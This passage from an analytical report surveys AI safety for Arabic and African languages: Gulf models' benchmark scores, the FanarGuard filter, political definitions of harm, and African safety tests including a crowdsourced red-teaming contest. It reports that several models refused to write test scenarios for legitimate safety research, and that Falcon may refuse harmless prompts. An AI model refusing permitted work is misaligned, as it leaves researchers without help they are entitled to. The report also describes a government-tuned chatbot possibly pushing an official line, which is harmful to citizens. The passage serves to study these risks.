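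On the day OpenAI published this policy, the news site Semafor reported a harder case. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) described a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that OpenAI was developing with G42, an Emirati AI company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

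People familiar with the project expected the model to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and perhaps to have content restrictions. One anonymous person who had worked on it told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The two sides were still working out the details at the time, and this account does not show whether OpenAI agreed or how the finished model behaves.

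If the model did follow that line, whether it broke OpenAI's policy would depend partly on who used it. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the UAE government and that the public would continue to have the global ChatGPT. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts covers products it provides directly to consumers, and a tool for civil servants may not be one. OpenAI could reply that its general rules for model behaviour apply everywhere, but it should still close the gap that its specific promise about localization leaves for government versions.

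The red lines would still apply, but they permit a lot. A ministry that uses the model to draft speeches supporting its policies is doing ordinary government work. If the ministry connected the same model to a public information service, citizens asking about an arrest or a protest might receive only the official account. That could amount to the large-scale manipulation that OpenAI forbids. The policy therefore has to cover where a government uses a model as well as how OpenAI trains it.

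Outside researchers would struggle to find out which of these was happening. They can test the global ChatGPT in Arabic, including whether it tells users when Emirati law has restricted an answer, but they may not have access to a version for government staff. For now, the public has only the company's promise and the anonymous account. OpenAI could let an independent group put the same politically sensitive questions to both versions and publish the differences.

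The UAE is also an important partner for OpenAI. According to Albergotti, a G42-backed investment company bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and G42 is helping to build a very large data centre as part of the Stargate project, which OpenAI leads with SoftBank. These ties give OpenAI more to lose by refusing a request, but they do not prove that it would bend its rules.

### Who gets a repair first

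Only the developer can repair a closed model, and the UAE project also suggests that doing so may not require a new model. To make a local version, OpenAI gives an existing model further training, because retraining from scratch would be prohibitively expensive. A person familiar with the method told Albergotti that small adjustments can draw out what a model has already learned about a dialect. Hausa would probably benefit from the same approach, although the model would have less text to draw on.

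The charity has little bargaining power with which to ask for such work. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, according to Anthropic. Suppose the charity handles 100,000 messages a month, each with 500 tokens of input and 200 of output:

| | Tokens a month | Monthly fee |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 50 million | $400 |
| Output | 20 million | $800 |
| Total | 70 million | $1,200 |

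The charity would pay $14,400 a year. If a good Hausa safety test costs $90,000, the developer would need more than six years of those fees to cover it, before paying for computing or repairs. The charity would pay even less for a cheaper model. A hundred similar services would pay $1.44 million a year, and the test would cost about 6 per cent of that. The developer's incentive therefore depends heavily on how many customers need the same repair.

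Developers do not always serve the largest populations first, though. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and the UAE roughly 11 million, far fewer than the number of Hausa speakers, but each country has a government or a wealthy company that can negotiate on behalf of many users. Two projects cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that Hausa health services would do better to approach a developer together, or through a government, than one at a time. As a group, they could ask for Hausa safety results as a condition of the contract and agree in advance how quickly the developer must respond when a nurse reports a dangerous answer.

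## Arabic models and safeguards built in the Gulf

A government that wants AI suited to its own language can negotiate with a frontier developer, as the UAE did over a version of ChatGPT, or fund its own models. Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have backed Arabic models, and researchers in the region have built a safety filter and several tests. Arabic has more than 400 million speakers, and these three states have money and research institutes that northern Nigeria lacks. If regional institutions can supply good safeguards for any underserved language, they should be able to do so for Arabic.

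### Who builds the models

The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, built the Fanar platform with sponsorship from Qatar's communications ministry. The platform's first technical report, *Fanar* (2025), describes two language models. QCRI trained one, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch on nearly 1 trillion tokens of Arabic, English and computer code. It made the other by further training Google's open-weight Gemma 2 on the same data.

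The second version puts more emphasis on independence. According to *Fanar 2.0* (2026), QCRI handles everything from data collection to safety evaluation and daily operation without outside providers. Yet its main model, with 27 billion parameters, is a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 3. Qatar is rich and has its own research institute, but it still used localization for its largest model.

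The other three families also have state backing. Jais comes from Inception, a company in the Emirati group G42, and from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre. ALLaM comes from the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency.

The builders have written more about culture than about preventing harm. *SalamahBench*, an Arabic safety test (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), finds that published accounts of Fanar and ALLaM emphasise cultural and linguistic fit. QCRI fine-tuned Fanar in several rounds, saving the better examples for the later ones, and then trained it on people's or models' preferences between answers. Abdelnasser and colleagues argue that this improves how well Fanar follows instructions but doesn't target harms specific to Arabic. Inception included safety instructions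 when it fine-tuned an earlier chat version of Jais on 10 million examples, according to *AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025).

### How safely the models answer

Abdelnasser and colleagues tested the models themselves. They merged nine existing sets of harmful prompts, most of them translated, and sorted the prompts into 11 kinds of harm and a twelfth group for everything else. Two AI models screened the prompts, and people settled the disagreements and checked the categories. The March 2026 version had 8,170 prompts in standard Arabic, the formal language of news and schooling. A revision in September had 8,270, each translated into five dialects.

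The table gives the share of answers that a filter labelled unsafe or borderline, averaged across kinds of harm so that each counts equally.

| Model | March, standard Arabic | September, standard Arabic | September, five dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon H1R (UAE) | 4.8% | 4.5% | Not tested |
| Fanar 2 (Qatar) | 6.0% | 11.4% | 12.5 to 13.6% |
| Fanar 1 (Qatar) | 10.2% | 10.3% | Not tested |
| ALLaM 2 (Saudi Arabia) | 15.1% | 7.4% | 5.8 to 8.3% |
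| Jais 2 (UAE) | 25.8% | 26.1% | Not tested |
| Karnak (Egypt) | Not tested | 21.5% | 24.1 to 26.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 (Alibaba, China) | Not tested | 1.3% | 3.4 to 5.9% |

Falcon and Jais both come from Abu Dhabi, but Jais gave unsafe answers more than five times as often. On prompts about weapons of mass destruction and explosives, the rate was 32.0 per cent for Jais and 3.5 per cent for Falcon. Money and state support do not guarantee a safe model, since developers with similar resources can get very different results.

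Falcon's low rate may come with a tendency to refuse harmless prompts too. It refused about 95 per cent of the prompts, but every prompt was harmful, so the test did not measure this. Fanar 2 and ALLaM 2 changed places between March and September, while the other three models hardly moved, so this evidence does not establish that either is safer than the other.

Averaging across categories also gives copyright as much weight as weapons. Fanar 1 failed on 54.8 per cent of prompts about intellectual property, and that category accounts for about half of its average failure rate. A hospital choosing a model would do better to look at the separate scores, but there is none for bad medical advice. Abdelnasser and colleagues left out unqualified medical, legal and financial advice because automated judges could not reliably check whether an answer carried a proper disclaimer.

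The choice of judge matters as much in Arabic as it did in Singapore's joint exercise. These figures rely on Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which matched human labels on 84.7 per cent of 1,440 answers, compared with 65.3 per cent for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and 59.0 per cent for PolyGuard. Of the answers about violent crime that people labelled unsafe, Qwen3Guard caught 83 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for Llama Guard 4 and 8 per cent for PolyGuard.

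### Regional models compared with frontier models

SalamahBench does not include a closed frontier model, so it cannot show whether Fanar is safer in Arabic than ChatGPT or Claude. The closest comparison it offers is Qwen 3.8, a general open-weight model that Alibaba did not build for Arabic in particular. Qwen scored better than every Arabic model in the table. Alibaba also made the judge, which might miss some of the same problems that Qwen does. But Llama Guard and PolyGuard also flagged no more than 1 per cent of Qwen's answers in standard Arabic, though both miss many unsafe answers.

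An older comparison, MBZUAI's *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives* (2025), includes a frontier model. It reports about 3,500 harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, nearly 4,000 from Jais and more than 5,700 from Meta's LLaMA 3. These totals combine grades from two political perspectives, so they are hard to convert into failure rates. GPT-4o also graded all the answers, including its own, which makes its small lead over Jais unconvincing.

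Mubarak and colleagues tested whether models can recognise harmful prompts. They scored each model by the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. GPT-4o scored 89.0 per cent and a small Qwen model 81.7, while the Arabic models Fanar, ALLaM and Jais scored 78.9, 47.1 and 35.3. A program that called every prompt harmless would have scored 47.3, slightly more than ALLaM. All these models are now old, and a model that labels prompts badly may still answer them safely, but the results do not support the idea that an Arabic model is safer because it is Arabic.

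The regional models did better on local norms. In a QCRI test of culturally sensitive questions, human raters gave low marks to about 20 per cent of answers from Fanar and ALLaM, compared with 30 to 37 per cent from general models including GPT-4o. Most of the questions came from exchanges that Fanar's users had objected to, so the selection probably worked against Fanar. The Gulf developers seem to have narrowed the gap in how models handle local norms while remaining behind on harms that developers everywhere already try to prevent.

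### Native writers and dialects

AraSafe, also from QCRI, avoids the problem of translated prompts. Companies in Egypt and Syria recruited 110 Arabic speakers, who wrote more than 120,000 prompts over three months. Mubarak and colleagues randomly sampled 12,141 of them, and two experts labelled each one. About 90 per cent were harmless, so the test is closer to ordinary use than one made up entirely of attacks.

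The experts agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether a prompt was harmful. They disagreed, for example, about a question on how to treat a broken bone, which one called safe and the other called a request for non-expert medical advice. A health service would receive such questions every day and would need its own rule for them.

The writers were much less varied than the Arab world. Seventy-four came from Egypt and 23 from Syria, while only one came from Saudi Arabia and none from Qatar or the UAE. Both experts were Egyptian men. A Qatari institute produced a test with almost no Gulf Arabs among its writers, so the way an Emirati user would describe a danger could easily be missing. Mubarak and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. Funding secured native writers, but the recruiters' location strongly influenced whose knowledge went into the test.

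Arabic speakers also rarely talk in standard Arabic at home, but software classified 84 per cent of the AraSafe prompts as standard Arabic, and a manual check found closer to 90 per cent. The writers were told to use their own dialects too.

The September version of SalamahBench partly fills this gap with prompts in Saudi, Moroccan, Syrian, Lebanese and Egyptian Arabic. Failure rates rose slightly in dialect for Fanar and Karnak, while ALLaM's average change was too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen's rate rose proportionally more but remained below those of the Arabic models. Its weakness was concentrated in intellectual property, where failures rose from 3.0 per cent in standard Arabic to between 17.5 and 33.1 per cent in dialect.

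Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash generated the dialect versions. Native speakers have so far checked only 120 of the Egyptian translations, which they rated 4.85 out of 5 on average. Unnatural wording may therefore explain some of the differences in the other dialects.

The models also answered dialect questions almost entirely in standard Arabic (98.5 per cent of sampled answers). A Moroccan patient who writes in dialect because she left school early might get a correct warning but not fully understand it, and a count of unsafe answers would not include that failure.

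### FanarGuard

QCRI also built a filter. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, give the example of a user who asks whether it is all right to eat frog meat. An answer that calls it a safe delicacy would pass an ordinary filter, but it conflicts with dietary norms in many Arab societies. FanarGuard therefore gives every answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for cultural fit. Building it took five steps:

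1. The team collected safe and unsafe English examples from public datasets and put them through Google Translate.
2. AI models wrote about 22,000 questions on sensitive topics. Other models answered them, with instructions to follow either Arab and Middle Eastern norms or Western ones.
3. A panel of AI judges, drawn from four models, scored the answers. The team averaged the judges' scores for harmlessness but kept only the lowest score for cultural fit.
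4. Most answers had scored well, so the team discarded many of the good ones to balance the set. This left 468,000 pairs of prompts and answers for harmlessness, and 434,000 for cultural fit.
5. The team trained three small models, with 0.4, 2 and 4 billion parameters, to predict the two scores.

Keeping the lowest score makes the filter strict. If three judges score an answer 5 for cultural fit and the fourth scores it 2, the average is 4.25, but FanarGuard learns to predict 2. Two of the four judges come from Alibaba, one from Google and one from Cohere, and none is an Arabic model. The training scores therefore reflect what models from Chinese, American and Canadian developers have learned about Arab norms.

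The team therefore compared the filter's scores with those of human raters. It took questions that had drawn complaints in Fanar's chat service, added some from other sources, and had annotators remove those that did not depend on culture, which left 1,008. Three bilingual raters scored 1,448 answers to them. On average, the largest version of FanarGuard differed from the raters' average score by 0.79 points, while each rater differed from the other two by 0.80. Ordinary AI judges given written instructions were off by 0.91.

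The evidence doesn't quite show that the filter judges culture as well as a person. Fatehkia and colleagues compared each human rater with the average of two people but the filter with the average of three, which is more stable and so easier to match. On a separate measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect, the human raters scored 0.64 and the filter 0.54. The filter still came fairly close for a model of its size, and it clearly outperformed the larger judge models that helped train it.

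FanarGuard also performed well on tests of ordinary harms. In English, the version with 2 billion parameters had an average F1 score of 0.84 across five public tests, while WildGuard, which has 7 billion, scored 0.86. On Arabic translations of the same tests, which matter more to a Gulf service, FanarGuard scored 0.82 and WildGuard scored 0.57. A PolyGuard version with 8 billion parameters scored 0.83 in Arabic, so FanarGuard's main advantages are its small size and its cultural score.

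FanarGuard did less well in an outside test by Abdelnasser and colleagues. Of the 120 answers they ran it on, people had labelled 24 unsafe, and it caught only 7 of those. The sample is small, and the test counted any score of 3 or more as safe, whereas Fatehkia and colleagues had chosen the cut-off that gave the best results on training data. A stricter cut-off would probably have caught more of the unsafe answers.

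### One answer, two definitions of harm

Few people in the Gulf would defend the frog meat answer, but answers about politics are harder to judge. In *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a Chinese safety test for Arab users and added about 3,000 questions on regional subjects, for a total of 5,799. They graded answers to a subset of the questions twice, once from a government's perspective and once from an opposition's.

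One question concerns government corruption in Lebanon. As MBZUAI explains, an answer is harmful from the opposition's perspective if it denies claims of corruption, and harmful from the government's if its language could incite unrest. Applied to three invented answers, those criteria would give roughly these results:

| Invented answer | Government's perspective | Opposition's perspective |
|---|---|---|
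| Corruption claims are rumours that enemies of the state spread | Safe | Harmful |
| The whole cabinet are thieves, and people should storm the ministries | Harmful | Safe |
| Courts and auditors have examined several cases, with these findings | Safe | Safe |

If a tester used only the government's criteria, a model that covered up corruption would pass. Using the opposition's criteria as well can show which side a model favours, though it does not settle who is right. If 40 answers in 100 were harmful only by the opposition's criteria and 5 only by the government's, the model would be favouring the government, whatever its overall safety score.

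The method divides Lebanon's many parties into two sides, which leaves out people whom neither side represents. GPT-4o applied both sets of criteria, so an American company's model made the final judgment about what would offend each side. The test, which came from a university in a monarchy, is still one of the few safety tests that allow for disagreement about what counts as harm.

Definitions can also favour the powerful even when they don't mention politics. SalamahBench's instructions for recognising defamation cover statements that are "false, harmful, or reputation-damaging". Because of the "or", a literal reading would include a request for an accurate article about a minister's fraud. The industry definition behind these instructions requires a statement to be verifiably false, which protects journalists much better.

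### When cultural alignment becomes censorship

The objection to state-backed cultural alignment is that a government can present its own interests as the nation's values. FanarGuard's test questions cover eight themes, including religious insult and family norms, but also "Political & Geopolitical Sensitivity" and "Legal & Governance Norms". An accurate answer about a jailed government critic could therefore score 5 for harmlessness but 2 for cultural fit. If a service blocked that answer, the user could not tell whether it had violated a custom or offended the government.

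The FanarGuard team can reasonably reply that its topics started with complaints from users of an Arabic chat service, which the team then expanded, and not with a government list. Fatehkia and colleagues argue that people often experience violations of their norms as harmful or alienating, and that a model trained mostly on Western data will commit many of them. The filter also reports separate safety and cultural scores, so each deployer can set its own limits. A newspaper, for example, could block dangerous answers and ignore the cultural score.

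This reply works better for religion and food than for politics. Users offended by a frank answer about an arrest may complain, but users grateful for it have no reason to, so complaints reveal only one side's preferences. The team also set out to capture differences between Arab and Western views, leaving aside differences within Arab societies. As a result, an Arab feminist's or dissident's opinion may look Western.

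Fatehkia and colleagues also mention protecting the reputation of the institution that runs the model as a reason to catch such answers. This is ordinary caution for a private company, but when a ministry runs the model, it can mean suppressing criticism of the ministry. Adjustable limits do not prevent this, because the ministry adjusts them.

None of this shows that FanarGuard censors anyone. The filter is openly available, so outsiders could check by giving it equally critical and accurate answers about Qatar's government, a neighbouring government and a distant one, then comparing the cultural scores. If criticism of Qatar scored consistently lower, the objection would have solid support. Fanar 2 would be harder to examine because the March version of SalamahBench lists it as closed.

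### What the money bought

Gulf funding has paid for several families of Arabic models, a small filter that works about as well in Arabic as in English, and a large set of test prompts written by native speakers. It would be hard to build comparable models for a language without strong institutions, though similar tests would be much more affordable.

Mubarak and colleagues paid writers and labellers $7 an hour. At that rate, writing 12,000 prompts would cost $2,800 if each took two minutes, and having two experts label every prompt would cost another $2,800 if each expert needed one minute per prompt. Recruitment, training and quality checks would add to this, and experts in another country might cost more, but a modest grant could still cover a Hausa version. Mubarak and colleagues say that a similar approach would suit other underserved languages.

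Simple filters also take little computing power to train. The same team trained six small classifiers on 12,000 harmful prompts written by GPT-4o and a similar number of harmless questions. Training all six took about three hours on an old graphics processor. The best scored 67.6 per cent at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, well above ALLaM and Jais but below Fanar.

Despite its wealth, the Gulf still depends on foreign developers. QCRI built its largest model on one of Google's, translated its safety data with Google's software, and used an OpenAI model to write harmful examples. This was probably sensible, since repeating that work would have cost far more. But it means that sovereign AI in the Gulf consists mostly of control over adaptation, testing and operation, while many of the underlying models and tools still come from abroad.

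It is also unclear how much the new safeguards protect the public. The studies of FanarGuard, AraSafe and SalamahBench report results on prepared questions, which do not establish that any of these safeguards protects people in a public service. QCRI runs Fanar's live chat service and the research that produced FanarGuard, so it could connect the two more easily than almost any university team. It could answer the question by publishing how many of Fanar's live answers a filter blocks, whether the harmlessness or the cultural score triggered each block, and how often a human reviewer disagrees.

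## African-language models and safety testing

The Gulf states can spend a lot of money on one main language, but Africa has more than 2,000. Most of the people who build AI for African languages work in universities, small companies and volunteer networks with little computing power of their own. They have still produced several language models, along with safety tests that draw on the knowledge of African experts and native speakers. The tests provide far more information about safety than the models' documentation.

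### Masakhane and the choice of languages

Masakhane is a network of researchers, many of them volunteers, who build datasets and tools for African languages. It now has a formal organisation, the Masakhane Research Foundation in Kilifi, Kenya. The foundation anchors the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which supports locally developed AI and hopes to have an impact in healthcare, education, agriculture, climate and government services.

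The readiness report by Masakhane researchers rates Hausa and 14 other languages "fully ready" for safety benchmarks, ten "mostly ready" and 33 "emerging". Almost every other African language needs what Azime and colleagues call foundational support. They put a language in this group if it is missing from FLORES-200, a translation test built by researchers at Meta, with Nigerian Pidgin the only exception.

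This rule is practical because it is hard to compare how well models handle different languages without a standard test. But it also means that Meta's earlier choice of languages largely determined which African languages could be considered for a safety test.

### Models for African languages

Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained its own model from scratch. *InkubaLM* (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which has 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 billion tokens, mostly in Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Training took 16 days on eight graphics processors, or 3,072 processor-hours, which would cost about $9,200 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. Tonja and colleagues thank Microsoft for the computing credits but report that training ran on Google's cloud in Southeast Asia.

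The model is weak. On an exam with four options per question, it averaged 26 per cent across the five African languages, about the same as guessing. Of seven models, it was the best at judging the sentiment of Swahili texts and the worst for Hausa. Tonja and colleagues tested it on four language tasks, none of which concerned safety. They leave safety testing to deployers, whom they advise to do it before using the model in any application. Lelapa AI's download page for the model, *InkubaLM-0.4B*, lists a licence that rules out commercial use.

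Nigeria chose to localize an existing model. According to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025), the government formed a partnership with Awarri, a Lagos start-up, in September 2024. A year later they released N-ATLaS, which the federal communications ministry oversees. According to the model's documentation, Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM*, it is based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Awarri fine-tuned it on about 392 million tokens, including roughly 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Google Translate and OpenAI's models produced some of this text.

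Awarri removed toxic content from the training data and had people rate the model's answers. Across 140 evaluations in Hausa, the model scored 5.00 out of 5 for usefulness but only 1.11 for bias and fairness. The documentation mentions "some bias issues" without describing them. It gives an overall Hausa average of 3.98, but the simple mean of the six published scores is 3.59, so the fairness score may have had little weight in that average.

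The N-ATLaS documentation gives no refusal or over-refusal rates in any language. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards, so a deployer cannot assume that N-ATLaS kept whatever safeguards Llama 3 had.

The charity in northern Nigeria would also have trouble with the licence, which allows free use only by projects with up to 1,000 active users in any 30-day period. A service for 25,000 mothers would need a separate agreement. The terms state that neither Awarri nor the ministry is liable for damages, so the woman who received the rat-poison answer would probably have to seek a remedy from the charity. The project's lead engineer told TechCabal that the first release was "literally geared towards developers", so somebody else would have to build the service and most of its safeguards.

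In Tanzania, the company Sartify built Pawa, an assistant for people who speak Swahili and English. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, includes Sartify's Swahili model in its Builders programme. The model is meant to handle the mixture of Swahili and English common in East Africa. The Citizen, a Tanzanian newspaper, calls Pawa's first model proprietary, which indicates that Sartify controls it but not whether Sartify trained it from scratch. Sartify's chief executive told the newspaper that Pawa would make AI "accessible, secure, and effective for all", but a deployer would still need test results to know whether it meets that aim.

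Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* describes another Swahili model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 small enough to run on a user's device without an internet connection. This suits areas with poor coverage, but it can also limit safeguards. A nurse cannot review answers that stay on the phone, and the company cannot send a correction until the phone reconnects.

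In *AfriGuard*, Azime and colleagues tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen that other researchers had trained further on African languages. The larger one, with 9 billion parameters, was the best open-weight model tested at labelling prompts as safe or unsafe, with an F1 score of 90.6 per cent. But when it answered the prompts in African languages, it scored only 55.1 out of 100 for safety, compared with 82.7 for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 96.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

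The judge was another version of GPT-5.6, so its scores may be biased towards Luna. That bias would not explain the wide gap between the adapted model and Gemini. As in the Gulf, a model built for a region's languages was no safer in them than a leading general model. A model that detects harmful requests this well could still be useful as a filter around another model.

### UbuntuGuard

The experiments with BabelSafe suggested that a nurse could improve a filter by giving it a written rule, if the filter could apply the rule in Hausa. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested this kind of filtering in ten African languages, including Hausa. They built their benchmark in five steps:

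1. They started with questions that 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda had written for a Google project, the Amplify Initiative. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders.
2. GPT-5 read each question, with details such as its subject and country, and wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond.
3. Two other AI models wrote a pair of conversations for each question. In one, the assistant followed the rules. In the other, it broke at least one.
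4. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages.
5. An AI model scored the test translations, and the team discarded any pair in which either the rules or the conversation scored 70 per cent or less.

One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. A translated list of Western harms could easily miss that belief, so the first step added local knowledge. Software did almost all the later work. Four native speakers, one each for Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, each checked 20 translations to set the 70 per cent threshold, which the team then applied to every language.

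The threshold cut Igbo from 388 test items to 98, and Nyanja, a language of Malawi, from 144 to 39. An eleventh language, Tumbuka, dropped out because its translations scored close to zero. Machine translation therefore produced few or no usable test items for some of the languages that most needed a test.

Abdullahi and colleagues ran eight guard models and seven general models on the finished benchmark. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for all the guard models and three of the general models.

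| Model | Rules and conversation in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Rules and conversation in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
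| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (general) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The other four general models scored between 96 and 99 per cent in English and between 70 and 75 per cent when everything was in an African language. The African-language scores are less reassuring than they look, because about half the conversations break a rule, so a program that flagged every conversation would have an F1 score of about 67 per cent. Several of the filters did no better than that. The first five guards in the table work from fixed categories of harm, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test of whether an assistant followed particular rules.

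The last two columns are the most useful comparison for the charity. Of the ten models designed to work from written instructions, eight did better when the rules stayed in English. A Hausa-speaking nurse might get better results by writing her rule about *shinkafar bera* in English, with the poison's name in Hausa. English may have done better partly because the rules were poorly machine-translated, so it is worth trying a carefully written Hausa version too.

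The 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's safety filter scored 26 points lower than the 20-billion version when all the text was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training in English made the larger filter less flexible, but they did not test that explanation.

Error rates also varied a lot between languages. When the rules and conversations were in the same African language, the models misjudged 24 per cent of the Swahili items and 44 per cent of the Nyanja ones. The Nyanja figure is much less certain because it is based on only 39 items.

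None of these models had trained on African-language rules and conversations. UbuntuGuard includes about 15,000 such items for training, so a developer could test whether training on them improves the scores. But the team scored only the test translations for quality, so someone would first have to check the training items.

### The GSMA and Zindi challenge

UbuntuGuard began with invited experts, while the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* came from an open contest on Zindi, an African platform for data science competitions. The GSMA, a trade body for mobile operators, presented the benchmark in July 2026 and reports that 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models behave harmfully. The organisers kept 4,216 of them, from 307 people.

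The organisers kept one submission in ten. Besides those the models resisted, they removed near-duplicates, badly structured entries and failures that did not recur when they repeated the test. Every item in the benchmark has already worked against a model, so the total does not measure how often models fail.

Swahili (33.4 per cent) and Hausa (21.6 per cent) make up 55 per cent of the benchmark. Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan bring the total to 95 per cent. An open contest attracts entries in the languages its participants speak, so it tends to leave out languages that few trained programmers speak. Organisers could correct for this by reserving prize money for smaller languages.

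Hausa's share is about 910 items, a lot for a language with so few safety tests. But only 7.7 per cent of the whole benchmark concerns unsafe medical advice. If the proportion is the same in Hausa, the charity would find about 70 relevant items.

Several AI models graded each submission on a 20-point scale for how clearly the target model had failed and how culturally specific the attempt was. With 42,000 entries, some automation was unavoidable. Using several models to grade reduces the effect of any one model's mistakes, but it helps little when they all lack the same knowledge.

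A model judge that did not know the name *shinkafar bera*, for example, might reject the rat-poison answer for lack of evidence. Grading by models could therefore discard the failures that only local people recognise, while keeping those that resemble harms already familiar in English. Oppong and colleagues avoided using a model judge in their study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

The organisers could measure this problem by asking Hausa speakers to review 300 rejected entries, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. If the reviewers found 30 real failures that the judges had missed, the organisers could estimate that about a tenth of the rejected Hausa entries had been wrongly rejected.

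### AfriHate

Building filters also requires examples of what people write to each other. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) assembled datasets of hate speech and abusive language. They came from 23 institutions, including Bayero University in Kano. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) describes AfriHate as covering posts from the social network X in 15 African languages, each labelled hateful, abusive or neutral.

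Separating abuse from hatred lets a service treat them differently. A patient who swears at a health assistant because it misunderstood her should still get an answer, but a message urging violence against a neighbouring ethnic group needs a different response.

Hateful posts are hard to collect in large numbers because most posts are harmless. If 1 per cent of the posts in a language were hateful, a team would have to label 20,000 randomly chosen posts to find about 200 hateful ones. Searching for known slurs would find them faster, but a filter trained on the results might learn to recognise only those words. If a language has few users on X, there may also not be enough posts to search.

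AfriHate would not have caught the rat-poison answer, which contains no insult. The people who made it may be more useful to the charity than the dataset itself. Researchers in Kano already know how to build and label a Hausa dataset, so work on a health-safety test would not have to start from scratch.

### Where the money and computing power come from

African researchers did much of the work on these projects, but nearly every project depended on foreign money, models or computers:

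| Project | Source of support | Models and tools from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM | Computing credits from Microsoft | Google's cloud computers |
| N-ATLaS | Nigeria's federal government, with Awarri | Llama 3, Google Translate and OpenAI's models |
| AfriGuard | Lacuna Fund and Google.org; model access from Cohere Labs | Grok 3 and Google Translate |
| UbuntuGuard | Questions from Google's Amplify Initiative; computing from a company called Modal | GPT-5, Llama, Qwen and Google Translate |
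| Readiness report | MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium | Existing tests and models, including Google's and OpenAI's |

The dependence can cause unexpected trouble. The AfriGuard team needed realistic scenarios about subjects such as ethnic tension to test safeguards, but several models refused to write them or lacked current knowledge of the countries. The team chose Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, partly to avoid these problems.

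The largest sums go to language technology in general. The Gates Foundation's grant record *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) lists $4,998,785 over 40 months, or about $1.5 million a year, for models and tools in African languages. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) describes a separate call for datasets in 50 languages, backed by the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm, and British and Canadian government aid programmes.

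The Gates Foundation, Google.org, Microsoft and the Masakhane hub back a third programme, LINGUA Africa. HapaKenya (2026) reports that the programme offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000 and up to $400,000 in credits for Microsoft's and Google's clouds. A team can use the credits to train a model, but not to pay a nurse who labels dangerous answers. A winner with plenty of credits and little cash would have good reason to generate and translate its data by machine.

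Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the 26 winning projects. Ten of the titles mention health or medicine, and others cover farming, education, justice and speech recognition. None mentions safety testing or filters. A health project may still test for dangerous answers even if its title doesn't mention it. Speech recognition also matters for safety, because an assistant that gets the name of a poison wrong cannot give a correct warning.

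These choices fit the hub's own aims as well as the funders' priorities, and 21 of the 26 winners gave an African country as their base. Many African researchers may consider a tool that works in their language more urgent than a filter for it. Of the 30 papers in the proceedings of the *7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing* (2026), one has a title about hate speech and none has a title about safety filters. The workshop is not fully independent evidence of their priorities, though, because researchers tend to write about what they have grants for.

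Publishing the rejected applications, or at least their subjects, would help settle the question. If many teams proposed safety tests and few won funding, the funders would be setting the agenda. If hardly anyone proposed them, the cause might be the wording of the call or what researchers wanted to do.

Researchers with outside funding have still published results that embarrass their funders. Google.org helped fund AfriGuard, in which Google's ShieldGemma filter scored 53.1 per cent at labelling prompts in African languages. The funders' influence over which subjects get studied is probably a bigger concern than their influence over the findings.

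### What happens after publication

These tests can help users mainly when a developer uses them to improve a model or a deployer adopts a filter that came out of the research. The UbuntuGuard and AfriGuard papers report experiments but document neither outcome. The GSMA calls its benchmark reusable but does not name a developer that has changed a model because of it. Companies may still have used these public tests without announcing it, and AfriGuard appeared only in October 2026.

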